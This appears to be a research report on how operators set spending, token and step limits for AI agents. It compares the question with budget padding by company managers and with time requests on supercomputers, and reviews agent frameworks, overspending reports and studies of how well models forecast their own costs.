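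Economic theory also suggests there will be less slack when a budget is final. Suppose the job costs between $40 and $60, with every cost in that range equally likely, and the finished work is worth $60 to head office. If head office will fund any request up to $60, a self-interested manager always asks for $60. The job costs $50 on average, so slack averages $10 and head office makes no profit.

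Now suppose head office announces beforehand that it will pay at most c. Managers whose jobs cost less than c ask for exactly c, and those whose jobs cost more cannot go ahead. The expected profit for head office is

(60 − c) × (c − 40) / 20

The first bracket is the profit on a funded job, and the rest is the chance that a job costs less than c. Average profit across all jobs is highest at c = $50, where it is $5. Half of the jobs go ahead, with an average of $5 of slack each, so average slack across all jobs falls from $10 to $2.50. But the other half don't go ahead, even though each would have been worth more than it cost, and the lost value also averages $2.50 across all jobs.

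The cap works only if managers believe head office will stick to it. If a manager turns down $50 and asks for $58, head office would rather agree and earn $2 than refuse and earn nothing. But if managers expect it to give in, even a manager whose job costs $42 will hold out for more. The bank in Dewatripont and Maskin's model has the same problem with second loans. A ban on revisions makes head office's refusal to pay more believable.

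This argument depends on who chooses the cap. In the model, head office sets it at $50, and the manager can only accept it or give up the job. An operator who sets an agent's limit alone can start higher. The cap would restrain padding as it does in the model only if someone else, such as a finance team, set the limit or had to approve it.

The argument also assumes that the manager knows the cost before asking. Suppose instead that the cost becomes clear only during the work, and that a job has used its $50 but needs $4 more to deliver $60 of value. If head office refuses the $4, it loses the whole $60. A manager who expects this has an honest reason to ask for more than $50 at the start. A final budget is therefore most useful when managers know the cost and hide it, and least useful when nobody knows the cost until the work is under way, as is usual with an AI agent.

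### From managers to operators

Operators rarely keep the tokens that an agent leaves unused, so they have a weaker motive to pad than the participants in most of the laboratory studies, but people also inflate requests when the benefit is less direct. Church, Kuang and Liu (2019), in *The effects of measurement basis and slack benefits on honesty*, had 81 students act as factory managers who requested steel. Some made their requests in dollars and others in pounds, at $1 per pound. The students could keep a tenth of any excess. In half of the conditions they received cash, and in the other half they received counters that they exchanged for the same amount of cash in another room.

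| Average honesty score | Paid in cash | Paid in counters |
|---|---|---|
| Request in pounds of steel | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| Request in dollars | 0.07 | 0.12 |

Students who requested steel by weight were less honest when they were paid in counters rather than cash, perhaps because their inflated requests felt less connected to the money. For requests in dollars, the form of payment made no significant difference. Even the most honest group took about three quarters of the slack available. If operators also benefit indirectly from a high limit, there is little reason to expect them to show more restraint when setting limits in tokens rather than dollars. The comparison is imperfect because the counters had a definite cash value, while an unused token allowance may be worth nothing to the operator.

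Operators may also find a high limit easy to justify because it seems to help other people. Colleagues or customers waiting for a task want it finished, just as the assistants in the 2012 experiments stood to gain from an inflated budget. The students padded somewhat more when they shared the benefit with an assistant, and much less when they knew the assistant preferred an honest figure. An operator whose colleagues openly object to inflated limits might show similar restraint.

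Operators more closely resemble the managers at the telecoms company, who padded their budgets because they would be in trouble if the money ran out. Operators likewise face many of the consequences when an agent stops before finishing. They are often in a worse position than managers, who can overspend most company budgets if they are willing to explain why, because software that enforces a fixed limit stops the run whatever the reason. One manager at the Irish agribusiness company said "I can explain why I am over budget and who caused it", and was relaxed about depending on other departments.

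Managers can often postpone work as well. At the public utility, a manager who had to pay for an unexpected job would drop a less urgent one. An operator can do this only if the task divides into parts that are useful on their own. If the agent is halfway through moving a company's records to a new system, there may be nothing sensible to drop. For such tasks, the pressure to ask for more at the start should be greater than in most companies that accountants have studied.

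Operators may also face less scrutiny. The software stops any run that reaches a fixed limit, so someone will notice if a run costs too much. But the software does not check whether a task that usually costs $40 needs a $100 limit, and a run that finishes at $40 triggers no alarm. On its own, a fixed limit therefore resembles the combination of strict targets and weak cost control that was associated with the most slack in Lau's survey. This is the main reason to doubt that Van der Stede's finding of less slack under rigid control would apply to AI task limits.

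Limits for AI agents might be easier to scrutinize than company departments' budgets. Finance staff often depend on a manager's account of what the work requires, while a reviewer of agent limits can look up how much similar runs used. If the reviewer can also reject a limit before the run starts, the set-up is closer to that of the Irish agribusiness company, or to the experiment in which the power to reject cut slack by half. Forbidding increases would therefore most likely lead operators to set higher limits where nobody reviews them, with a well-informed reviewer removing much of the padding. The field evidence for this is thin, since it comes mainly from interviews at four companies and a survey of 52 production managers. None of these studies compared the same manager's requests with and without the chance of a later revision.

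## What happens on supercomputers that kill jobs at a preset time?

A supercomputer consists of many linked computers that hundreds of researchers share. To run a program on it, a user submits a job, which states how many processors the program needs and the longest time it may run. The job waits in a queue until the scheduler, the software that allots the processors, starts it. If the job is still running when the requested time is up, the scheduler kills it, so the user can't overrun and explain afterwards, as a manager who overspends a company budget usually can.

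Users normally cannot extend the time they requested for a job once it has started, although some systems can extend it automatically. The person who chooses this limit also wants the job to finish, like the operator of an AI agent. Computing centres log both the requested time and the actual running time, so their records cover many millions of these limits.

### Why a short request helps the user

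Asking for too much time can delay a job's start on most of these machines because of how schedulers fill gaps. Suppose a machine has 100 processors, and one job is using 60 of them from noon until 2 pm. The next job in the queue needs 80, so it has to wait, which would leave 40 processors idle for two hours. The scheduler reserves 80 processors for the waiting job at 2 pm and looks further down the queue for a job that fits the gap. A job that needs 30 processors for 90 minutes can start at once, because it will finish before the reservation begins. Computer scientists call this backfilling.

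If the owner of the small job had asked for three hours to be safe, the job would have had to wait. The scheduler would have to plan for the job still holding 30 processors at 2 pm, which would leave only 70 for the job that needs 80. Backfilling also explains why the scheduler kills jobs that overrun. If the small job started at noon with a 90-minute limit and was still running at 2 pm, the larger job could not start on time.

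*Modeling, Evaluating, and Improving the Performance of Supercomputer Scheduling* (Tsafrir, 2006) cites a study of five supercomputers over 11 years in which backfilling raised average processor use from 40–60% to around 70%. Researchers who checked the records of machines that use backfilling consistently found that users' time requests were inaccurate, even though backfilling should encourage accuracy. A short request can get a job started sooner, but one that is too short gets the job killed.

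### How much of the requested time jobs use

Three large sets of records show how far users' requests exceed what their jobs need. *Machine Learning-Based Runtime Prediction and Energy Optimization for HPC Job Scheduling* analyses completed jobs on Eagle, a supercomputer at the US laboratory NREL. Cochard and Simon's *IN2P3 Computing Center 2024 Workload Dataset* (2026) describes a year of jobs at a French centre for particle physics and astrophysics. King's College London's *HPC and Sustainability* (2026) covers six months on the university's machine.

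| Machine | Period | Jobs | Median share of requested time used |
|---|---|---|---|
| King's College London | July–December 2025 | 2.9 million | 2% |
| Eagle | 2018–2023 | 7.3 million | 6.7% |
| IN2P3 | 2024 | 44.7 million | about 10% |

The 2% figure exaggerates how much people at King's pad their time limits. The scheduler there gives a job 24 hours if the user doesn't state a time, and 23% of jobs had exactly that limit. A half-hour job with the default limit uses 2% of its time, though nobody chose that limit. But the default doesn't explain all of the unused time, because even among jobs with a limit of an hour or less, the median job used only 12% of its limit.

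Low utilisation doesn't prove padding either. In the earlier worked example, the median run would use just under 10% of the best fixed limit, and 1% of runs would hit it. The French figures are similar, with a median of about 10% for completed jobs and 1.2% of all jobs running out of time. Users who were uncertain enough could have chosen such limits without padding.

Most users at the French centre were probably less uncertain than that. They usually submit jobs in large batches, and someone who has seen the first few jobs finish should have some idea of how long similar ones will take. (One user submitted 28% of all the jobs, so one person's habits weigh heavily in the figures.)

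The Eagle study also suggests that much of the unused time was padding. Shorter limits based on forecasts from each user's past jobs would have cut excess reserved processor time by 65%, even with a 200% safety margin added. Some of that excess may still have been a sensible buffer, because a margin that is large enough for most jobs can be too small for a few important ones.

Jobs on Eagle were often cut off even though the typical user requested many times more time than needed. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) also analysed Eagle's records in *TARE* and found that 11% of jobs ran past their requested time, which normally means that the scheduler killed them. Some users may have saved their work and let the limit end the job on purpose, while others presumably guessed too low.

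### Round numbers and the maximum

Users don't seem to work out a separate limit for each job. In *Modeling User Runtime Estimates*, Tsafrir, Etsion and Feitelson (2005) studied logs from several supercomputers and found that about 20 values, such as ten minutes or one hour, covered 90% of all requests, and five values covered half. At the San Diego Supercomputer Center, the median user of one machine had requested only three different times.

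The longest time a machine allows is always a popular choice. On a machine at Cornell, users requested the maximum of 18 hours for 24% of jobs. About 60% of requests there were for more than an hour, but only 40% of jobs ran that long. Tsafrir and colleagues think users ask for the maximum because they don't know how long their jobs will take and don't want them killed.

In the decision model, operators also choose the highest limit the software accepts if a larger limit has no drawback for them. Requesting the maximum on a supercomputer can delay the job, because it is usually too long to backfill, but the delay may be too small to notice. Half of the jobs at the French centre started within 17 seconds of becoming eligible to run, and the median wait at King's was five minutes. When a job finishes early, its processors become available to others at once.

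Researchers long disagreed about whether inaccurate requests harm other users. In many simulations, jobs waited less when every request was double the true running time than when every request was exact. Tsafrir (2010), in *Using Inaccurate Estimates Accurately*, traced this result to the way the simulations represented padding. If every request is exactly double, the scheduler can still tell short jobs from long ones. Jobs also finish earlier than planned, leaving gaps that short jobs can fill, which lowers the average wait but delays large jobs at the head of the queue.

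Real requests are less informative, because users may ask for 18 hours for both a ten-minute job and a ten-hour job. If every user requested the maximum, backfilling would almost stop. Padding therefore does more harm by hiding the differences between jobs than by overstating how long they all take.

### How users explain their requests

*Considering Time in Designing Large-Scale Systems for Scientific Computing* (Chen, Poon and colleagues, 2016) draws on 26 interviews with 15 scientists, engineers and staff who worked with the supercomputers at NERSC, a US national computing centre. One scientist ran simulations that typically took 20 minutes but had sometimes taken 45, and asked for an hour each time. For larger simulations, which took between an hour and a half and two and a half hours, the scientist asked for three.

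These limits are mostly padding. If the past runs are a good guide, at most 15 minutes of the one-hour request and 30 minutes of the three-hour request are padding. The uncertainty comes largely from the machine, because one user's heavy use of the shared file system can slow down everyone else's jobs. The scientist also admitted to going "quite a bit higher than I think it needs" because "I don't have a good system for dealing with job failure." If a job hits its limit, the user can lose the work, the time spent waiting in the queue, and the hours deducted from the project's yearly allowance. The decision model implies that a better way of recovering from failure would make a lower request sensible.

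An earlier analysis of NERSC's records found that 60% of jobs needed only half the time their users requested. The centre deducts hours based on how long a job runs, so a longer request does not by itself use up more of the allowance.

The yearly allowance can be raised, but it also gives people a reason to ask for too much. Each project requests processor hours for the coming year, and every quarter the centre reviews usage and moves hours from projects that are using less than expected to those that need more. One scientist asked for 15 million hours, received 12 million, and ended the year with 15 million after a series of small increases. Another asked for 62 million and received 50 million. "We should have asked for 75 million hours because we really need 62 million," the scientist concluded. Managers who expect head office to trim every request have the same motive, and the scientist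 had it even though the allowance could be increased later.

Users of British computing centres also pad their time requests. For *FAIR-Compute*, Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven organisations that run or fund research computing and surveyed ten people, mostly administrators and engineers who support users. Both groups described persistent overestimation. The researchers model a long request as a kind of insurance against the job being killed, and they recommend treating padding as a permanent feature of these systems. They also note that most centres record what a job reserved but not how much useful work it did, so users who ask for too much attract little attention.

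### An experiment without the threat

If users pad mainly because they fear losing a job, their requests should become much more accurate when that danger disappears. Lee, Schwartzman and colleagues tested this on supercomputer users in *Are User Runtime Estimates Inherently Inaccurate?* (2004). They asked users for an estimate that the scheduler would not use to kill the job, and offered a tangible reward for accuracy. About half the users gave a better estimate than before, but average accuracy barely changed.

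Lee's later dissertation, *On the user-scheduler relationship in high-performance computing*, reports an average inaccuracy of 61% before the change and 57% after it. Lee calls the common belief that users pad their estimates the "Padding Hypothesis" and concludes that the result disproves it. If users had known how long their jobs would take and had only added time for safety, they could have given the true figure once the danger was gone, and most of the error should have disappeared. It fell by only four percentage points, so the users evidently did not know how long their jobs would take.

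*Highly Accurate Prediction of Jobs Runtime Classes* (2016) summarises the experiment as showing that users were quite confident in their estimates and probably could not improve them much. This makes it hard to correct padding by urging users to estimate better. Someone who feels sure of a wrong estimate has little reason to look up how long similar jobs took.

However, the average error doesn't measure how far the requests fell, because people who are bad at forecasting can pad much less and still be just as inaccurate. Suppose a job is equally likely to take one hour or three, and a cautious user asks for three. The request is two hours too long half of the time, so the average error is one hour. If the job wouldn't be killed for running over, the user might guess one hour instead. That guess is two hours too short half of the time, so the average error is still one hour, even though the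 estimate is two thirds lower.

The experiment also removed the threat and added a reward at the same time. Both changes should have improved accuracy, so the small combined effect is hard to explain if users knew their running times. But some users may have kept using a familiar round number out of habit, or decided that the reward wasn't worth the effort of checking old jobs.

The experiment thus rules out the simplest fear explanation, in which people know what they need and inflate it. It doesn't rule out the decision model's version, in which people who can't forecast their needs ask for more because a cut-off is damaging. For an AI agent, this would mean that allowing a limit to be raised mid-run might lower the initial limit but would not make it a good estimate of what the run needs.

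The data from King's provide a rough test of the same question. During the six months in the study, the university did not enforce memory limits, so the scheduler killed no jobs for using more memory than they had requested. The median job used only 9% of the memory it requested, and the median was 4% among jobs that requested more than the default of about one gigabyte. Some users may not have known that they could safely exceed their requests, and a few made huge requests because they confused memory per processor with memory per job. Still, asking for far too much was just as common when the limit was not enforced.

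### Large jobs come closer to their limits

The median job is a poor guide to how people treat large jobs, because most jobs are small. At the French centre, the median share of requested time that jobs used rises from about 10% to more than 20% when each job is weighted by how long it ran. Cochard and Simon attribute this partly to users studying their long jobs more carefully.

Xiao and colleagues found a much stronger pattern on Eagle and on Mira and Intrepid, two older machines at Argonne National Laboratory in the US. They ranked jobs by the computing time they used and scored each estimate by dividing the smaller of the estimated and actual times by the larger, so that 1 is perfect. The top tenth of jobs used 81–87% of all computing time. For those jobs, users' requests were on average more accurate than a machine-learning model's forecasts.

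| | Eagle | Mira | Intrepid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' requests, cheapest tenth of jobs | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Users' requests, most expensive tenth | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Machine-learning forecasts, most expensive tenth | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Share of the most expensive tenth that ran past the request | 34% | 32% | 26% |

These scores make the users look more careful than they were. A job that the scheduler kills at its limit has used all of its requested time, so the request counts as almost perfect even though it was too short. On these machines, that applies to between a quarter and a third of the jobs that consumed the most resources. Tsafrir and colleagues describe another distortion, which comes from the maximum time a machine allows. If that maximum is 18 hours, a job that runs for 17 must have requested between 17 and 18, so it has used at least 94% of its request no matter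 how little thought the user gave it. Ranking jobs by what they consumed also tends to select those that ran long relative to their requests.

A simulation in *TARE* avoids the ranking problem by identifying large jobs from the requests alone, before the jobs run. The simulated scheduler used machine-learning forecasts for most jobs but the user's own request for the largest tenth. On four queues from Mira and Intrepid, this reduced the average wait by up to 8% and increased the number of backfilled jobs by 50–115%. Requests for large jobs therefore contain useful information, though less than the table suggests.

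If operators of AI agents behave similarly, their limits will be loosest, relative to need, on small routine runs. The possible damage doesn't always grow with a run's expected use. A small task can also go badly wrong, for example if the agent has permission to delete files, and a limit of ten or twenty times the expected use lets a malfunctioning agent continue far beyond what the task needs.

### A queue has no harm threshold

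Every machine in these records enforces its time limits, so the records show how high people set fixed limits but not how much lower the same people would set limits they could raise mid-run. Supercomputer limits are meant to help the scheduler plan and to keep a broken program from occupying processors forever, whereas a limit on an AI agent may have to stop a fault before it does unacceptable damage.

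Because of this difference, a computing centre can often work around padding. Tsafrir designed a scheduler that uses the requested time only to decide when to kill a job. For planning, it predicts a job's running time from the average of the same user's last two jobs, and revises the prediction if the job runs longer. In simulations, this improved performance by up to a factor of two without changing how users made requests. The French centre's scheduler similarly allots about 30% more memory than the machines contain, because jobs rarely need all their requested memory at the same time. If they do, the system kills the excess jobs and reruns them later.

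Both methods work only if most jobs use far less than their limits. An operator worried about harm can't rely on that, because the limit matters most in the rare run that reaches it.

Supercomputer centres also cap the time a user can request. The cap was 18 hours at Cornell, and it is 48 hours for standard jobs at King's and seven days for most jobs at the French centre. An operator who has sole control over an agent's limit may face no such cap.

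Losing a run could do more or less harm than losing a job. A user whose job hits its limit must queue again, while an operator can often start another run immediately. But a stopped agent is more likely than a stopped simulation to leave something half done in the outside world. Operators also lack the one built-in incentive that supercomputer users have to keep requests short, because an agent with a low limit doesn't start any sooner.

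## How do people running AI agents set limits, and can they predict what a run needs?

Operators of AI agents often start from a limit that a software company chose. Gleap's customer-service software lets each agent spend up to $1 per run by default, which the company calls generous for most agents. An agent that only tags a support ticket needs far less, because it makes one or two calls to a language model. Operators who keep the default therefore give their smallest tasks the loosest limits relative to need, as supercomputer users often do. In PraisonAI, a toolkit for building agents, a dollar limit applies only if the programmer adds one.

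Computing centres have public logs, but there is no similar record of the limits that operators give to agents. Information about operators' choices comes from product manuals and users' questions on forums. Researchers have measured how much agents' costs vary and how well agents forecast them, which helps to show how large a sensible buffer would be.

### What happens at the limit

Gleap instructs an agent to finish or summarise its work once it has spent three quarters of its budget. At the limit, Gleap stops the run and marks it as over budget, so the operator can tell it apart from an ordinary failure. PraisonAI stops the run with an error. In its example, the agent has spent $1.25 against a limit of $1.00. Warp, which runs programming agents in the cloud, instead limits a team's spending over a period. New runs fail once the budget is used up, and Warp's *budget_exceeded* lists two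 remedies, increasing the budget or waiting for the next period.

LangChain's *GraphRecursionError* also recommends raising the limit. It covers LangGraph, the company's framework for building agents, which by default limits a run to 25 steps and ends it with an error if it reaches the limit. The company's troubleshooting guide, *GRAPH RECURSION LIMIT*, advises programmers who expected only a few steps to look for an infinite loop instead, and suggests a higher limit for complex programs that need more steps.

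Gleap advises operators to find out why an agent keeps hitting its limit before raising it. A tool may be returning too much data, or the instructions may be causing the agent to loop. Raising the limit would then make the same fault more expensive. But Gleap also advises leaving headroom above the expected cost, which is sensible if costs vary.

Guild, a platform for running agents, sets its limits to catch runaway agents, so healthy runs should stay well below them. Large tasks that involve many helper agents can still reach the limits, so Guild offers an "unlimited power mode" that raises four of them to the highest values the platform allows. The mode applies to a whole workspace, so an operator who turns it on for one large task also raises the limits for every routine run there.

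Guild warns that the raised token limit does not control costs, because 20 billion input tokens would cost tens of thousands of dollars. It recommends a separate daily, weekly or monthly spending budget, which an administrator can raise.

Guild's token count also leaves out cached tokens, text that the model provider has already processed and charges less to reuse. These can make up most of the bill. Bai and colleagues broke down the costs of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that cached text was the largest expense at every stage of a programming task. An operator could therefore set a seemingly tight token limit and still face a large bill.

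### Complaints about low defaults

LangGraph stops an agent after 25 steps by default, which has surprised several users. On LangChain's forum, UK59 asked in *How to set recursion_limit for create_agent (v1)?* how to raise the limit after an agent had reached it, and another user suggested 50. rkauf wrote in *Increasing recursion limit on deployment* that a limit of 100 worked on a local computer, but the same program stopped at 25 steps on LangChain's servers.

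It can also be hard to tell what a limit counts. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a user with a limit of 50 describes a run that made 17 model calls and 60 tool calls without reaching it. The user wanted to choose a sensible value but could not work out how the limit related to the agent's activity. An operator who can predict an agent's work well may still have to guess at a limit if it uses an unfamiliar unit.

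The limits in LangChain's products and advice have tended to rise. An older copy of its troubleshooting guide gives 100 as an example of a higher limit, and a later copy gives 1,000. The release notes in NewReleases' *github langchain-ai/langgraph 0.3.10* list a change that lets programmers replace the default limit of 25 with their own. According to *How much can I customize LLM calls in createDeepAgent()?*, a post on an unofficial forum, a newer LangChain product for longer tasks starts with a limit of 10,000.

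LangChain's coding agent ignores any limit below 25 and uses another setting or the default instead. According to LangChain's *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR*, a lower value would break otherwise valid runs. The minimum protects users from setting a limit too low by mistake, but it also prevents an operator from setting a lower limit for a task they know needs only ten steps.

None of this shows that complaints led LangChain to raise its limits, or that its users pad theirs. People whose limits work have no reason to post about them, and LangChain may have raised its limits because agents now take on longer tasks that need more steps. Cloudflare, which runs programs on its network, raised its default limit for multi-step programs from 1,024 steps to 10,000 (*Workflows step limit increased to 25,000 steps per instance*, 2026). It said the change would support longer and more complex programs, and the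 new limit applies to ordinary software as well as agents.

### Limits that people can extend

For programs that use the Copilot agent, GitHub's *Configure a session limit* describes a limit that can be raised. The programmer sets the limit in credits, and the software checks it after each model call. When the agent has used up the credits, the software waits for the user to decide whether to continue.

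Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, also lets people continue a run past its limit. Its *AI settings reference* gives a default of 25 requests for the agent. *Tips for Batching Requests in GitHub Copilot's Agent Mode*, a personal blog post, describes a prompt with a "Continue" button that lets the agent keep working.

For IntelliJ, another code editor, Microsoft recommends raising the limit from 25 requests to 100 before starting, because tasks that update old software can take a long time (*Configure settings for GitHub Copilot modernization to optimize the experience for IntelliJ*). If IntelliJ also lets users continue after reaching the limit, the higher limit probably means fewer interruptions rather than fewer lost runs. Under the decision model, people would also choose a high limit when top-ups are a nuisance, even if they could raise it later.

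LangGraph ends a run after 25 steps by default, while Visual Studio Code asks whether to continue after 25 requests. The matching numbers are weak evidence of how the two rules affect operators, because software companies chose both defaults and a step is not the same as a request. There is no known comparison, from an experiment or a company's records, of the limits operators choose when they can raise them mid-run and when they cannot.

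### Operators without a working limit

Khan's catalogue of overspending shows that some operators have the opposite problem to padding. Khan selected 21 open-source projects for building or running agents, each with at least 1,000 GitHub stars, a measure of popularity. Every project either offered a cost limit or had a user report that mentioned runaway spending in its title. Khan then searched the projects' public issue trackers for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept 110 of 167 candidate reports.

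Only 63 of these reports were confirmed cases of overspending. In another 28, the software's maintainers acknowledged that a limit was missing or broken. Fourteen were requests for budget features, and five were mixed. A second reader classified the reports independently and agreed with Khan's labels 89% of the time, but less often on what had caused each problem.

The catalogue cannot show how often agents overspend, because Khan looked for projects with cost problems and then searched them for more, and nobody knows how many runs finished without trouble. Khan also examined 20 popular agent projects without selecting for cost problems and found relevant reports in 12 of them. That suggests the problem is widespread among projects, but it doesn't give a rate per run, and only one person classified those reports.

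The losses were sometimes large for an individual. One user reported about $2,150 in unintended spending, and another spent $235 in four days on Anthropic's programming agent. In about 12 of the 110 reports, the main problem seemed to be that the software had no overall budget or that its budget had stopped working without anyone noticing. A working limit, even a heavily padded one, would have protected these operators better. A $100 limit on a $10 task would have prevented most of the $2,150 loss if it had all come from a single run.

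Other operators limited steps to control costs. Khan tested this with a task that made agents repeat themselves, using three frameworks that limit steps or turns. The target was at most $0.0054 in spending, and some runs cost almost 14 times as much. The amounts were tiny, but the same could happen with larger ones, because a limit of 20 steps does not restrict how much each step costs.

### Software that overestimates costs

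The default method in Khan's budget software reserves four to six times what a model call costs. It estimates the number of tokens from the request's length in bytes, which is quick but rough, and then doubles the estimate. The doubling has some justification, because in the worst case Khan found, the undoubled estimate was too low by a factor of 1.88.

Across 5,190 calls, the software reserved an average of 6.2 times the actual cost, but the median was 2.5 times. A minority of calls with very high reservations raised the average. A version that adjusts its estimates as it goes reduced the median to 2.1. Counting tokens exactly reduced reservations to between 1.0 and 1.1 times the cost, but added roughly one to two seconds to each call.

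For an operator who can wait that long, most of the difference between 2.5 and 1.1 is padding, though nobody chose it out of fear that a run would stop early. The software reserves too much because it is designed to keep spending below the limit. Operators, by contrast, have reason to overestimate so that the limit doesn't stop the run.

The software can lead operators to raise their limits by reserving more money for a task than the task is likely to cost. Khan gave an agent 40 small tasks and a limit of $0.05. The agent completed 22 tasks for $0.0404, and the software refused the other 18 because the remaining money was less than it would reserve for one task. At the average cost so far, that money would have paid for about five more.

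Running several agents at once makes this worse, because each agent needs its own reservation. In another of Khan's tests, three helper agents each made a call that cost 23 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent. The software reserved 31 units per call, using a much smaller safety factor than its default. The calls cost 69 units in total, but the operator needed a limit of at least 93 to run them at the same time.

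Large reservations also tie up money in a prepaid account. In Khan's example, a company that runs 1,000 sessions a day at an average of $0.50 each would spend $500 a day but need to reserve $3,000. A company that pays its bill afterwards would not have money tied up this way.

### How much costs vary between runs

An operator who could count tokens perfectly before each call still would not know how many calls a run will make. Bai and colleagues usually found a twofold spread between a model's attempts at the same task, and they found that costs varied more on expensive tasks. An operator may therefore need a larger buffer for expensive tasks.

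Knowing how hard a task would be for a person does not narrow the range of likely token use much. Experts had sorted the tasks by how long a professional programmer would need. About 7% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. Of the tasks rated at over an hour, 11% used fewer tokens than the average task rated at under 15 minutes.

Token use also depends on the model. On average, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. The ranking of models by token use was much the same on tasks that every model solved.

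Spending more on the same task did not make success much more likely. Bai and colleagues ranked each model's four attempts at a task by cost. Success rates rose modestly from the cheapest attempt to the second cheapest, then levelled off. In expensive attempts, agents more often reopened and re-edited files. Models also used more tokens on tasks that none of them solved than on tasks that all of them solved.

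This weakens the case for a very large buffer, because some of the runs that need it will fail anyway. The operator loses less when a limit stops a run that would have failed than when it stops one that was about to succeed.

### Asking the agent for a forecast

Operators could also ask the agent to forecast its usage. In Bai and colleagues' tests, the agent could inspect the program's files before forecasting but could not start fixing the problem. Even the best forecasts accounted for only about 15% of the variation in actual use. GPT-5.2's forecasts cost less than 6% as much as doing the task, but those of two older Claude models cost more than twice as much as the task.

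A forecast might improve once the work is under way. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested this with five models in four settings:

- Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the agent pushes boxes to marked squares;
- Search-R1, a set of questions that require several searches;
- SWE-bench, a collection of real programming problems; and
- Warehouse, a simulation in which the agent manages stock for 24 weeks with limits on money, time and storage space.

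The models first completed their runs without making any forecasts. The researchers then replayed each run, stopping at every turn except the last to ask the same model how much more it would need. The model could give a range or say the task was impossible. Each combination of model and setting produced between 2,000 and 3,000 forecasts.

In all 20 pairings, when a range missed the amount the run still needed, it was too low more often than too high, even late in the run. The table shows how often the range contained the true amount in successful runs.

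| Model | Sokoban | Search-R1 | SWE-bench | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 23% | 30% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45% | 37% | 22% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9% | 21% | 23% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 36% | 21% | 44% | 25% |
| Qwen3 235B | 11% | 0% | 7% | 17% |

Models that were good at the tasks were not reliably good at forecasting. Claude Opus 4.7 solved the most SWE-bench problems, but GPT-5.2 Instant gave better ranges. In the Warehouse setting, the researchers also compared the models' forecasts with a simple calculation that assumed spending would continue at its average rate so far. The models usually predicted storage space better, but the calculation often predicted cost just as well. Operators can make that calculation when a run has a known number of turns, as these did.

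Training helped, but unevenly. Lin and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to forecast a range for its remaining token use in the game Sokoban. The share of ranges that contained the true figure rose from 10.5% to 47%. That isn't a general ceiling, because it covers only one small model and one game. The same model reached 57% in Search-R1 and 78.5% when forecasting costs in Warehouse, but 0% in SWE-bench. Two other small models also scored 0% in Sokoban after training.

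When the researchers trained the model to give ranges 1,000 tokens wide, more than 90% of the ranges contained the true figure. But the limit for the whole task was only 2,500 tokens, and the midpoints of the ranges were typically wrong by 170%. Like a heavily padded limit, a range that wide is reliable because it leaves a lot of room for error, but it gives little information about how many tokens a run will need.

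The models were also slow to predict failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still rated the task achievable more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. This is a problem when limits can be raised, because an operator deciding whether to add budget may ask the agent if it can finish, and the answer is likely to favour adding more.

Stopping each run when the model first declared the task impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used on failed runs, depending on the model, but would have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Newer models may forecast better than the five in this study, but operators would need to test that on their own tasks before relying on it.

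### How large a buffer is justified

Suppose an agent forecasts that a task will cost $10. The operator knows that such forecasts tend to be low and assumes a median cost of $15. As in the earlier example, each dollar of limit costs the operator five cents, losing a run costs $200, and a top-up costs $5. If m is the median cost and s the log standard deviation, the best fixed limit B satisfies

z²/2 + s·z = ln(200 / (0.05·m·s·√(2π))), where z = ln(B/m)/s

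With m = 15 and s = 0.6, the right-hand side is 5.18 and z is 2.67, so B is 15·e^(0.6 × 2.67), or about $75. Replacing the $200 with $5 gives the best limit when it can be raised mid-run. The table shows how both limits depend on the spread of costs.

| Log standard deviation | Range of the middle two thirds of runs | Best raisable limit | Best fixed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | $11 to $21 | $27 | $42 |
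| 0.6 | $8 to $27 | $31 | $75 |
| 1 | $5.50 to $41 | $31 | $137 |

The first row suits a task that the operator has run often. The second or third row is more realistic for an operator who has only the agent's forecast, and a fixed limit of seven to fourteen times that forecast would then contain no padding.

Between the second and third rows, the best fixed limit almost doubles, while the best raisable limit stays at $31. Being able to add money during a run is therefore most valuable for unfamiliar tasks, which are also the hardest for agents and people to predict.

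If losing the run costs $20 rather than $200, the $75 limit falls to $46. The chance that an expensive run would have failed anyway matters less. If half the runs that reached the limit were going to fail, and stopping those cost the operator nothing, a cut-off would cost $100 on average and the best limit would still be about $65.

An operator who treats the forecast as roughly right could easily set the limit too low. Even if the operator adds 50% to the $10 forecast, half of the runs would need more than the resulting $15, and with a fixed limit all of those runs would be lost. After a few such losses, an operator might reasonably raise the limit to several times the agent's forecast.

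## Does an agent use more when its limit is higher?

A higher limit doesn't necessarily make ordinary runs more expensive. If a task needs $40 and the agent stops when it has finished, the run costs $40 whether the limit is $60 or $100. But if the agent spends $55 because $100 is available, the operator pays an extra $15 per run, or $15,000 over 1,000 runs.

The decision model assumed that a run's needs do not depend on its limit. In the worked example, each dollar of limit cost the operator five cents. If each dollar of limit also led the agent to waste ten cents per run, the best fixed limit would fall from $104 to about $73, assuming the waste never caused a cut-off. So an operator who knows that an agent spends more under a higher limit has a reason to set a lower one.

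### Parkinson's law

The naval historian C. Northcote Parkinson opened a satirical 1955 essay in *The Economist* with the line "work expands so as to fill the time available for its completion". Pollock, in *Parkinson's Laws and Painting the Bikeshed*, quotes the essay's example of an elderly woman who takes all day to send a postcard, a job that would take a busy man three minutes. Most of the essay is about a different claim, that government departments keep hiring however much work there is. That might explain why a department asks for more each year, but only the claim about time predicts that the same task will use more when its limit is higher.

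Psychologists have studied Parkinson's law. In an experiment that TIME described, the social psychologist Elliot Aronson gave some students five minutes to prepare a talk on smoking and others 15. Both groups then did a similar task with no time limit. The students who had been given five minutes again took about five, while those who had been given 15 took eight on average. The extra time had apparently changed how much work they thought such a task required. In a 1967 paper, Bryan and Locke explained Parkinson's law as goal-setting, in which people treat the time allowed as a target and pace themselves to meet it.

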